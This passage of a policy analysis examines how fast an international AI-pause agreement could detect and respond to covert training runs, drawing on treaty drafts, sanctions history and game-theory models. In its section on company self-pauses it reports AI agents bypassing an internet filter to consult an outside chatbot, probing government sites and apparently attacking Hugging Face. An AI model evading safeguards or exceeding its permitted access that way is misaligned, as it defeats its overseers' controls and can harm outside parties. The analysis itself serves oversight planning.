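Part of the delay was useful because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and made a fuller commitment in November 2004. Iran resumed converting uranium at Isfahan in August 2005, and the Board made its finding the next month. A faster referral might have ended the suspension sooner. But the first sanctions came eight months after Iran announced, in April 2006, that it had enriched uranium to the level used in reactors.

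Cochran's complaint that diplomacy is too slow for a one-month deadline seems understated given this record. A violator could have completed the 165-day training run nine times in a row during those 52 months.

A dispute between only two governments can also take years to resolve. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The treaty limiting missile defenses allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, but this one was about 700 km from the nearest border and did not face outward. In September 1989, about six years after the discovery, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy it. Of the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied, this was the only one that ended peacefully with the violation resolved.

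### How quickly a company can stop itself

On September 20, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run. By September 25, it had announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in any use of them with tools. The wider response therefore came at most five days after the incident. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connects the pause to incidents from the summer, which would mean the response was much slower.

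OpenAI's August pause came more slowly. The company found on July 20 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On August 18, 29 days later, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. OpenAI made a narrower decision in about a day. Reuters reported that on August 7, the morning after the company concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

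A company can stop itself this quickly because it holds the logs, knows whose model it is and controls the machines. Its executives need no outside approval, and if they are wrong they can restart the run. A rival company has none of these advantages. It can publish its suspicions, complain to a government or resume its own work. A government can order a company on its own territory to stop if the law allows it, but to stop another state it has to persuade, punish or attack that state.

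OpenAI's pauses therefore suggest a minimum response time for violations by others, and actual responses would probably take longer. The pauses also depended on the company taking its own evidence seriously, which it had failed to do with several warnings before the Hugging Face attack.

### The channels that exist

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce the model's risks, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no overall time limit for a case, and a developer has the right to respond to preliminary findings before being fined, so a contested case could take a long time. Under the EU's law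 on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and issued its first fine in December 2025. The Commission's powers under the AI Act, like the duty to notify, don't cover models kept off the European market.

The US government announced on September 25, 2026, that it and the Chinese government would set up a channel for AI incidents. It could deliver a question within minutes and help the two governments tell an accident from a deliberate breach, but it would not give either of them access to the other's data centers. Ifft says that the standing commissions set up under earlier bilateral treaties, which met in secret and could discuss classified information, were generally effective, so regular talks may do more than an emergency line.

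MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further by requiring a country to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it. But that decision requires consensus on an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If half of the 500 data centers in the false-alarm example were in one country, it would have about 60 false alarms a year, so monitors would need simpler checks to decide which ones to inspect.

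While inspectors wait to enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This would not stop anyone from sending the weights out by cable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection.

Two other rules in the draft could save more time. One is a presumption that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence (AI capable of destroying humanity), so accusers need not prove intent. The other requires owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors cannot be sufficiently sure how the chips are being used, even if nobody has proved a violation. A country that discovers a forbidden run on its territory must stop and report it. If a state or group keeps working toward superintelligence, the responses begin with diplomacy and sanctions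 and can escalate to disrupting the work.

### Should the parties agree on penalties in advance?

The War on the Rocks proposal would have the parties decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. This saves time because nobody has to negotiate the response during a crisis. It might also make a response more likely, which was Iklé's main concern. The best time to make these decisions is when relations are good. Krass observed in 1985 that political progress can reverse almost overnight, whereas a technical problem stays solved.

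Koch and colleagues recommend such planning but expect it to be hard. Negotiators of the missile defense treaty thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely, because the other side would almost certainly see it. Governments may also dislike admitting that they are preparing for a partner to cheat. The parties could at least grade violations as Ifft does, separating technical or unintentional breaches from those that matter mainly for political reasons and those of real military significance. Under an AI agreement, filing a declaration two days late should not bring the same penalty as hiding a run at five times the cap.

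The 2015 Iran deal shows how much time a prepared penalty can save. If a party to the deal notified the Security Council of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so countries friendly to Iran could not block the penalty. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, so the three countries took about six years to use the procedure. Russia and China also disputed that the sanctions were back in force, which made them less effective.

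Removing the veto altogether is also difficult, because states that expect to be outvoted will not accept a penalty they cannot stop. In 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy that would have removed the veto to ensure "swift and certain punishment" of violators. According to the New York Review of Books, this would have put the Soviet Union at the mercy of a majority led by the United States.

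The other objection is that automatic penalties can punish the innocent. If every first alarm in the earlier example triggered sanctions, about ten innocent owners would face them each month. A third party could also plant evidence to set two rivals against each other, and a wrongly sanctioned state might leave the agreement.

Inflexible plans can be dangerous in a crisis as well. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, describes Russia's dilemma in 1914. Mobilizing only against Austria would not have threatened Germany, but Russia could not have expanded a partial mobilization into a full one if Germany attacked. Full mobilization was the safer military precaution but risked provoking Germany to mobilize too.

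The objection about errors is much weaker for steps that are cheap and reversible. An alarm could automatically trigger a request for logs and then a short pause of the suspect cluster, while sanctions would still require a vote. Switching off 100,000 H100s for a week would cost the owner about $34 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The other parties could reimburse the owner if the alarm was false.

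## What detection lag must a verification regime beat?

If governments need 90 days to respond, monitors must find full secret training runs within about 65 days on average to have a 90 percent chance of catching one in time. If the violator only adds post-training to an existing model, a 90-day response comes too late even when monitors find the run on its first day. An agreement can gain time by setting the response in advance and by limiting the chips and models that a violator could start from.

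### The time budget

The available time consists of the length of the training run, $T$, the time needed to make the model usable, $U$, and the time its owner then needs to gain an advantage that others can no longer take away, $V$. Subtracting the response time, $R$, gives the longest lag that monitors can afford:

$$B = T + U + V - R$$

If this budget, $B$, is negative, even instant detection comes too late.

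If monitors are equally likely to find a violation on any day, with an average lag of $M$ days, the probability of finding it within the budget is $1-e^{-B/M}$. For a 90 percent chance, the average lag can be at most

$$M = \frac{B}{\ln 10} \approx \frac{B}{2.3}.$$

An average lag equal to the budget is too long, because 37 percent of violations would be detected too late. For a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation in time, the average lag can be 1.4 times the budget, but for a 99 percent chance it must be less than a quarter of the budget.

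The next table applies this to the running example of 100,000 H100s. All the inputs are illustrative, and all figures are in days.

| Violation | Training | Making it usable | Gaining the advantage | Response | Budget | Average lag for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 165 | 14 | 60 | 90 | 149 | 65 |
| Post-training of an existing model | 16 | 3 | 30 | 90 | −41 | None is short enough |
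| The same, with a response agreed in advance | 16 | 3 | 30 | 7 | 42 | 18 |
| Full run, counted from the start of a year's preparation | 365 + 165 | 14 | 60 | 90 | 514 | 223 |

These targets are demanding. A system with an average lag of 65 days would detect 99.6 percent of covert programs within a year. A system that detects 90 percent within a year has an average lag of about 159 days, which meets only the target for the case that includes preparation.

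That case depends on monitors being able to see the preparation and on governments being willing to act before training starts. It doesn't apply to a party that already runs a suitable cluster. It also treats discovery as equally likely during construction and training, although a large building site is easier to see than a change in what a data center computes. If monitors have a 50 percent chance of finding the site during the year of preparation, an overall detection chance of 90 percent requires an average lag of at most 93 days once training starts. If their chance during preparation is 80 percent, the average lag during training can be up to 215 days.

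### Which inputs hold up

Adding a day to any input changes the budget by one day, so the input with the widest range can change it most. This table varies one input at a time for the full run.

| Input | Value used (days) | Plausible range (days) | Resulting budget (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 165 | 36 to 231 | 20 to 215 |
| Making the model usable | 14 | 1 to 28 | 136 to 163 |
| Gaining the advantage | 60 | 3 to 180 | 92 to 269 |
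| Response | 90 | 5 to 1,592 | 234 to −1,353 |

The shortest training time is for the largest data center of December 2025, and the longest is for 100,000 H100s at low utilization. Of the responses, the fastest was OpenAI's pause of its own training in September 2026, and the slowest was the first UN sanctions on Iran, which came 52 months after the discovery of its enrichment plant.

Response time therefore matters most. Between states, 90 days is probably realistic only if they have agreed on the response beforehand.

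Some of the other inputs are too generous. Developers in 2026 could use a new model within about a day of having a usable checkpoint, so 14 or even three days is too long for a violator in a hurry. If the other parties fear hacking, 60 or 30 days is also too long, because a model could steal secrets in its first week.

A violator could also have a forbidden model before the run ends. If the cap is $10^{26}$ FLOP, the 165-day run has used twice that amount by day 66. The violator could then copy the checkpoint, interrupt the main run and finish 16 days of post-training by day 82.

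| Violation, with hacking as the feared use | Training | Making it usable | Gaining the advantage | Response | Budget | Average lag for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 165 | 1 | 7 | 90 | 83 | 36 |
| Checkpoint at twice the cap | 82 | 1 | 7 | 90 | 0 | None is short enough |
| Post-training, with a response agreed in advance | 16 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 7 |

The 149 days in the original example fall to zero if the violator uses an early checkpoint for hacking. If the other parties fear only a research lead that takes six months to build, the same checkpoint leaves 173 days. They therefore have to decide what they fear before they can say how fast monitoring must be.

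Sampled logs could in theory meet even the 17-day budget on declared chips, since they would have a 90 percent chance of revealing a run of this size within about 11 days. No method described so far offers a similar chance of detection on undeclared chips.

A seven-day response would also require everyone to act almost immediately. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory and the executive council orders an inspection, the country has 24 hours to open the site. This leaves about one day for the council to decide, for inspectors to find evidence and for someone to switch off the chips. The five days are half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such replies, and Scher and colleagues think even this may be too long. A seven-day response would leave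 no time for a second check like the three-week one in the false-alarm example, which alone would exceed the 17-day budget.

### A budget that shrinks during a pause

The budget can also change while the agreement is in force. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months during a pause and that research capacity doubles every year. A follower six months behind that secretly resumes work on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the waiting leader. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has far more chips by then.

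Suppose the leader needs three months to respond. On the first day, monitors have nine months to detect a run, and their average lag must be 3.9 months for a 90 percent chance of detecting it in time. Two years later, they have 2.7 months, and the average lag must be 1.2 months. The time the follower needs has roughly halved, but the permitted lag has fallen by 70 percent because the response still takes three months.

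Faster detection costs money, and in Gan's model countries pay for monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from cooperating. They reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring postpones the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

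The dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, so they are examples, not forecasts. But the direction seems right as long as the parties keep installing chips. This is a problem for the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If the parties also stopped installing chips, the follower's catch-up time would shrink much more slowly, or not at all.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets limits far below the frontier of 2025.

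| Level | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | Larger training runs need approval and monitoring | 16 H100s take about a week to do this much, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | No larger post-training runs, including on models made before the agreement | Many such models have public weights, so governments can prevent large changes to them but not their use |
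| $10^{24}$ FLOP | No larger training runs | It is slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in 2025 and leaves some room for better methods |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in declared, monitored facilities | A cluster of this size would need about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, and few individuals own one |

The authors would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. For the same reason, they would rather set the limits too low than discover a dangerous level by crossing it. The prohibition is strict even by 2025 standards. MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate that developers had by then trained about 30 models with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the limit.

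A low limit gains time in two ways. First, a large run breaks it sooner. 100,000 H100s reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about eight hours but need 33 days to reach $10^{26}$, so under the lower limit almost the whole run is a violation that monitors may report. Second, a low limit leaves a gap between permitted and dangerous models. The largest permitted run uses one five-hundredth of the compute of the $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP run in the example. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a permitted run will match that run's model after 5.7 years. If they become 16 times as efficient each year, it will take 2.2 years.

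Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient chips. The head of its technical body could lower the training limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the executive council approved it for longer.

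The low limits are much less effective against further training of models that already exist. Reinforcement learning with $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP would be illegal, since it exceeds the post-training limit 500-fold, but it would still take only 16 days on 100,000 hidden chips.

There is also a gap at the beginning, because countries would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. A party with 100,000 chips could complete seven of these short post-training runs in that time. The paper mentions a staged alternative that would bring in clusters of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within the next 30 days. This would close the most dangerous part of the gap sooner, but the paper warns that staging might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

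### Fewer chips, longer runs

The rule on clusters lengthens a covert run by limiting how many chips a violator can use in secret. With a tenth of the chips, a run takes ten times as long. The next table shows how this and other changes would affect the hardest original case, post-training with a 90-day response.

| Change to the agreement | Budget (days) | Average lag for 90% (days) |
|---|---|---|
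| None | −41 | None is short enough |
| Existing models are weaker, so the violator must first add $10^{26}$ FLOP of training | −8 | None is short enough |
| Governments respond in seven days | 42 | 18 |
| The violator has only 10,000 hidden chips | 108 | 47 |
| Seven-day response and 10,000 chips | 191 | 83 |
| All three changes | 522 | 227 |

Limiting a violator's chips has the largest effect, and it makes a low starting point more valuable. The extra $10^{26}$ FLOP takes 33 days on 100,000 chips but 11 months on 10,000. With a 90-day response and no other changes, the budget becomes positive only if the violator has fewer than about 29,000 hidden chips. The estimates above of unaccounted chips worldwide are much higher, from 300,000 to a million, though one violator would probably control only some of them.

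The draft would also let the executive council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Manufacturers could replace old chips and expand modestly, but a country could not build up a stock that would let it leave the agreement and advance quickly. The rules for selling chip-making equipment are stricter than those for selling chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner has left the agreement. According to MIRI, a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The notice period adds a year of warning only if the country leaves openly.

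Destroying all AI chips and the means to make them would gain the most time. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because they expect monitoring to work and want people to keep the benefits of existing models. As a result, their agreement depends more on fast detection.

Setting limits lower also gives monitors more to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level of compute at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point." For satellites, it is about 10,000 H100s. If methods improve threefold a year, a violation that needs 100,000 H100s today will need 10,000 in 2.1 years, and satellites may then miss the site. Chip-by-chip monitoring inside declared data centers doesn't have this problem, because inspectors can watch each chip just as well when a violation needs only a few chips. But this monitoring becomes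 more expensive as more owners have enough chips to cheat.

### What data centers may run

A data center may keep its chips but agree to use them only for certain work. Under the MIRI draft, monitors could limit how quickly chips exchange data, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Larger permitted training runs could use only methods on an approved list, so an unknown method in a declared run would be evidence of forbidden research.

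These rules would make declared chips less useful to a violator, which would lengthen the run much as removing chips would. Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates that sufficiently strict limits could gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough, but sees no assurance of this once AI speeds up research. Adding a year to the budget would make even the post-training case manageable with a 90-day response. The rules would not affect chips at sites that monitors have not found.

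The limits become harder to enforce if running an existing model is dangerous. Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement to prevent training because they thought it unclear whether models from August 2025 could do much to bring superintelligence closer. They warned that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. AI has since taken on more of the research at the companies that make it, so an agreement signed now would probably need some of those controls.

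### A breakout time for AI

An online essay from September 2026 proposes setting the limits by working backward from the time governments need. It follows the example of the Iran deal, which was meant to secure a year of breakout time. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. The essay uses "gravely dangerous" mainly for AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help someone carry out a biological weapons attack.

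The author wants a breakout time of at least two to three years. The parties could achieve this with different combinations of models and chips, allowing fewer chips if they allowed a stronger model. They would tighten the limits if a better training method leaked or someone released a powerful model.

The target is deliberately longer than the year that the author thinks governments need. AI progress is so hard to predict that an estimate of three years might turn out to be one, and an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. With a 90-day response, the budgets would be:

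| True breakout time | Budget (days) | Average lag for 90% (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1,005 | 436 |
| One year | 275 | 119 |
| Four months | 32 | 14 |

If an estimate may be wrong by a factor of three, there is a good case for a large margin. An error that size could leave monitors with a task they probably cannot manage if the target is one year, but they might still manage if it is three. But a long breakout time doesn't make a slow response acceptable, since even three years is less than the 52 months that passed before the first UN sanctions on Iran.

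### Can the parties reach two to three years?

The author thinks self-improving AI was only one to two years away in September 2026. If that is right, the permitted level would have to be below the best models of the time. The author therefore favors destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models.

Destroying the closed models would gain only limited time, because anyone may already have a copy of the open-weight models and could start from the best of them. The author puts the gap between the best closed and open models at six to eight months, and Epoch AI's figures suggest about four. Adding four to eight months to one or two years gives a breakout time of 16 to 32 months, so the target might still be out of reach without strict limits on chips.

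Inspectors also could not confirm that a developer had destroyed its last copy of a model. A developer that secretly kept one would face weaker rivals, because those that complied would have lost a valuable product. Monitors would also overestimate the cheater's breakout time, because it would start further ahead than they assumed. Destruction would still have some value without full verification, because it makes it harder for outsiders to steal the weights or train their own models on the output.

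Because AI progress accelerates itself, the choice of starting point matters more than it did for uranium. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the progress and three for the second. If the parties stop halfway, someone with the same resources could break out in three months. Even if they stop at the beginning, a breakout would take less than two years. Gan also considers a slower version that lasts 36 months, in which a two-year breakout time would be possible.

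A covert project would be slower because it has fewer chips. In Gan's model, a project with a quarter of the leader's compute moves at half the speed, and one with a hundredth moves at a tenth. The second half of the progress would take the smaller project about 30 months, which is within the proposed range, but would take the larger one only about six. A strict limit on hidden chips could therefore make up for a fairly advanced starting point.

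The parties would also have to agree on an estimate of breakout time. Experts could calculate Iran's from its centrifuges and stock of uranium. For AI, the calculation depends on how quickly training methods improve, and estimates of that rate range from threefold to 60-fold a year. It also depends on how far a permitted model is from a dangerous one, which nobody knows.

A country with the best models would want an estimate that let it keep them, and a country with many chips would want one that let it keep its chips. If the agreement used the decision rules in MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a stricter limit after the first 30 days. The adjustable threshold is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it gives the parties something new to argue about whenever methods improve.

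Testing could narrow the disagreement. MIRI would let the draft's technical body test new models securely and use the results to update the training limits. Such tests can show what a permitted model does today, but not how quickly a determined team could turn it into a dangerous one. To learn that, the body would have to let a supervised team try, with about as many chips as a violator might have, and this is research that the agreement exists to prevent.

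## What is discovery still worth once the model exists?

Discovering a finished model can still limit how widely the violator uses it and give others time to prepare, although it cannot get the model back. The prospect of late discovery can even deter cheating if a penalty is likely to follow and the violator has gained nothing permanent by then.

### What late discovery cannot undo

By the time others find a finished run, the violator has copies of the weights, knows how it made them and may already have results from using them.

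A violator that deleted every copy of the model would still know how to make another. Its staff know which experiments succeeded, so a second attempt could skip the experimentation and take 165 days instead of eleven months in the running example. An agreement could bar the staff from AI work, but they would keep that knowledge.

Results are just as hard to take back, though some, such as stolen passwords, lose their value once others know about the model.

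### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes verifying that a model's weights have been deleted as an unsolved problem. It estimates that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also spreads many copies across many chips. Locking the weights inside secure hardware wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer could extract them far more easily than an outsider could.

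A proof of secure erasure can show that a particular device has overwritten its memory. A verifier gives the device a task that it can finish in time only by doing so. In the simplest version, the verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory and then asks for it back. A device that had kept the weights would have no room for all the data. The device could cheat by having a second machine answer for it, so most earlier methods assumed that it had no outside help. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed three protocols that assume only that the device's connection to its helper is slow.

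Such a proof covers one device at one moment. If the owner copied the weights to a drive the week before, every server that inspectors know about could still pass. If there are ten copies and inspectors have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have only about a 60 percent chance of finding them all. In practice, they also would not know how many copies there were.

This is also a problem for a violator that wants to make amends. Even if it deleted everything, it could not prove that it had, so a penalty that lasts until it proves deletion would never end. A settlement has to depend on something inspectors can check, such as how many chips the violator has and what it is using them for.

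### What discovery can still limit

Running many copies of a model takes many chips, even though the model itself can be stored on a drive. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s could run at most 175,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model. If governments shut down the violator's main cluster but missed 1,000 hidden chips, the violator could still run about 1,750 copies, a hundredth as many. Losing the rest would badly slow AI research, which also needs chips for experiments, but it would do much less to stop a hacking campaign, which might need only a few dozen copies.

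Governments also can't cut off chips they don't know about. Satellite detection becomes unreliable for sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and a site of that size could run 17,500 copies of the model.

On declared chips, inspectors could look for the forbidden model. Shavit notes that the random snapshots proposed for training could also cover inference, because a running model's weights are in the chip's memory. The owner would have to account for every snapshot, so slightly altering the weights would not be enough to disguise the model. *The Closing Window* recommends that the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model trigger at least this kind of inference monitoring, along with surveillance to keep the weights from leaving. It warns that even this may not be enough, and considers training much easier to restrain than inference, so monitors who missed the training would face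 a harder task.

Cutting off the supply of chips affects further training as well as use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares this with nuclear policy, where a country that breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the paper suggests trade restrictions, chips that deactivate themselves when they exceed a compute limit, and revocable licenses (digital permits that a chip needs to keep working). The technical measures work only on chips with the necessary features, and a careful violator would avoid those chips.

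A violator that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them from a country outside the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative states. They also expect cloud providers and host governments to notice violations on their own machines sooner than an international inspector would, if they have suitable channels to report them.

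Exposure can backfire if nobody responds, because a violator with no secret left to protect can sell its model openly, recruit more staff and use all its declared chips. Iran installed nearly all of its 19,000 centrifuges after the world knew about Natanz.

### Preparing defenses and repairing the monitoring

A warning is useful even to a government that cannot stop the violator. If the model is good at hacking, companies can repair their software, replace passwords and disconnect critical machines. If its main use is research, rivals can protect their own secrets and reconsider how far behind they are.

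In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing such defenses before anyone knows who will lead the AI race. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. It would make late discovery less harmful, since a country with working defenses loses less before it learns of the model. But general preparations may not fit a model whose abilities nobody has seen, and discovery can show which defenses are urgent. War on the Rocks considers warning a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still useful because it can reduce the harm from surprise.

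Discovery also lets monitors study how enforcement failed. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing parties from acquiring chips outside the control system, finding any capacity that is already outside it, and preventing escape from inside it. They find that existing proposals focus on the third task more than the first two. Investigators can ask which task failed. If the violator used old chips that never appeared in a register, for example, better logs on declared chips would not have helped. The investigation may also uncover related violations, as the AI companies' searches did in 2026.

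### Would it restart the race?

The injured parties may decide that the violation releases them from their own pledges, which is fair and reduces the violator's advantage if they can catch up. Their speed would depend partly on what they can learn from the violator. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. They learn from distillation, proven efficiency improvements, published ideas and sometimes stolen secrets, but a secret model gives competitors fewer ways to learn from it. An agreement could require a proven violator to hand over its methods, but that would spread a dangerous technique to more parties.

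Gan calculates when the threat to resume is enough to deter cheating. In the paper's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches

$$\frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 32\%.$$

This requirement is low because the cheater has much more to lose than to gain. But if a country cheats anyway, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. Late discovery has no value in this model because Gan assumes that a successful breakout is permanent and that nobody can punish the cheater afterwards.

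The threat to restart also has to be credible. Restarting helps the leader recover its position but makes a catastrophe more likely. When Gan replaces the example's assumed risks with those of a simulated takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race from the start and 2.3 percent if both keep a 36-month pause. At those odds, the leader would rather let the other side cheat than restart. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of the pause, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

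Under a milder assumption, a race carries a 28 percent risk and the leader would restart from the first day. But the pause is then worth so little that the two countries would pay for enough monitoring for only about three days. These probabilities come from a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger, but it is plausible that a race dangerous enough to justify a pause would be too dangerous to use as a threat.

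A late discovery could have worse consequences than a race. A government that believes its rival is about to threaten its existence might be willing to go to war to prevent that.

A limited release would be safer than abandoning the agreement. The parties could decide in advance that if one of them cheats, the others may train up to the violator's level. In the running example, each of the others could do one run of $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP. This would restore the balance without an open-ended race, though it would create several dangerous models instead of one. It would also give the next violator a stronger starting point.

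### Late but likely, or early but unlikely?

Suppose a violator gains $g$ for every month it uses its model and expects to use it for $M$ months. With probability $q$, others discover the violation and make it pay a penalty $L$. The prospect deters cheating if

$$qL > gM.$$

Let the monthly gain be 1, so that penalties are measured in months of gain. The model is useful for at most 24 months, after which lawful models are just as good. Assume for now that discovery always leads to a penalty and ends the use of the model. If monitors have a 20 percent chance of finding it at month 3 and otherwise never do, the violator can expect $0.2\times3 + 0.8\times24 = 19.8$ months of use. To deter the violator, the penalty must then exceed $19.8/0.2 = 99$ months of gain.

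The table compares three monitoring systems. In the last column, the violator also gets a permanent gain worth 200 if it can use the model for 12 months.

| Chance and time of discovery | Expected months of use | Penalty needed | Penalty needed with a permanent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at month 3 | 19.8 | 99 | 899 |
| 95% at month 18 | 18.3 | 19 | 230 |
| 95% at month 3 | 4.1 | 4 | 15 |

Without a permanent gain from the run, late but near-certain discovery deters much better than early but unlikely discovery. If the largest penalty governments can impose is 60, only the late system deters. Speeding up the early system hardly helps, because even with a 20 percent chance of discovery on the first day, the penalty would have to exceed 96. Early discovery becomes the better deterrent once its probability exceeds about 60 percent.

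If the gain is permanent, however, discovery at month 18 always comes too late to prevent it, and discovery at month 3 prevents it only one time in five. With a maximum penalty of 60, neither system deters cheating, and only discovery that is both early and nearly certain still does. The 230 in the table is optimistic because it depends on the violator accepting the penalty, and a party with a decisive lead might refuse.

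A few hidden copies make less difference. If they let the violator keep a tenth of its monthly gain after discovery, the penalties needed without a permanent gain rise to about 101, 20 and 6. A weak response raises the required penalty more. If governments act on only three in ten discoveries and the violator otherwise carries on, the late system needs a penalty of 78 instead of 19. Iklé's doubts about what follows detection therefore apply even more to a system that finds violations late.

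The violator must also care about a penalty a year and a half away. Shavit assumes a party that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, and late discovery threatens such a party. It matters much less to a leader who expects to be out of office by then, or to a government that plans to reveal the model anyway once it is strong enough.

### When little time remains to punish

In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon study how the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, affects such threats. Their model has two rival states, neither of which can directly observe whether the other is complying.

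In the first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. This oversight makes compliance visible to the rival, because a government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove that they are keeping an agreement. In the second stage, each state chooses in each period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives.

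In the second stage, states show restraint because cheating can be punished in later periods. As they come to believe that AGI is near, verification does less to deter cheating because fewer periods remain in which to punish it.

A simple calculation, separate from RAND's model, illustrates the effect. Suppose cheating is worth 10, and after discovery the other side can impose a penalty of 1 a month until AGI arrives. If discovery is certain but takes six months, the threat deters cheating only while AGI is more than 16 months away. With the same delay but only a 50 percent chance of discovery, AGI must be more than 26 months away. When AGI is five months away, the total penalty can be no more than 5, even if discovery is immediate and certain.

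A government that wrongly expects AGI within months has the same incentive to cheat as one that is right. The result also probably draws too sharp a cutoff for a gradual transition. If AGI takes a year or two to spread through an economy and an army, rivals can still retaliate during that time.

RAND finds that fear of a catastrophe deters some cheating, because a state that creates the danger would also suffer from it. This doesn't stop a state that cheats mainly to get there first, so deterring that state requires detection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

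$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, $D$ is the damage if it fails, and $I$ is the cost of attempting it. With $\pi = 0.9$ and $I = 1$, raising $D$ from 10 to 100 raises the required prize from 2.2 to 12.2. Greater damage from a failed strike therefore makes an attack less attractive.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the size of the disaster does not affect the decision, because the other side will go ahead anyway and waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. If the rival is honoring a pause, waiting does reduce the danger, and RAND's assumption is more realistic. But once each side suspects the other of cheating, the paper's more pessimistic model becomes relevant.

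### Can consequences outlast the arrival of AGI?

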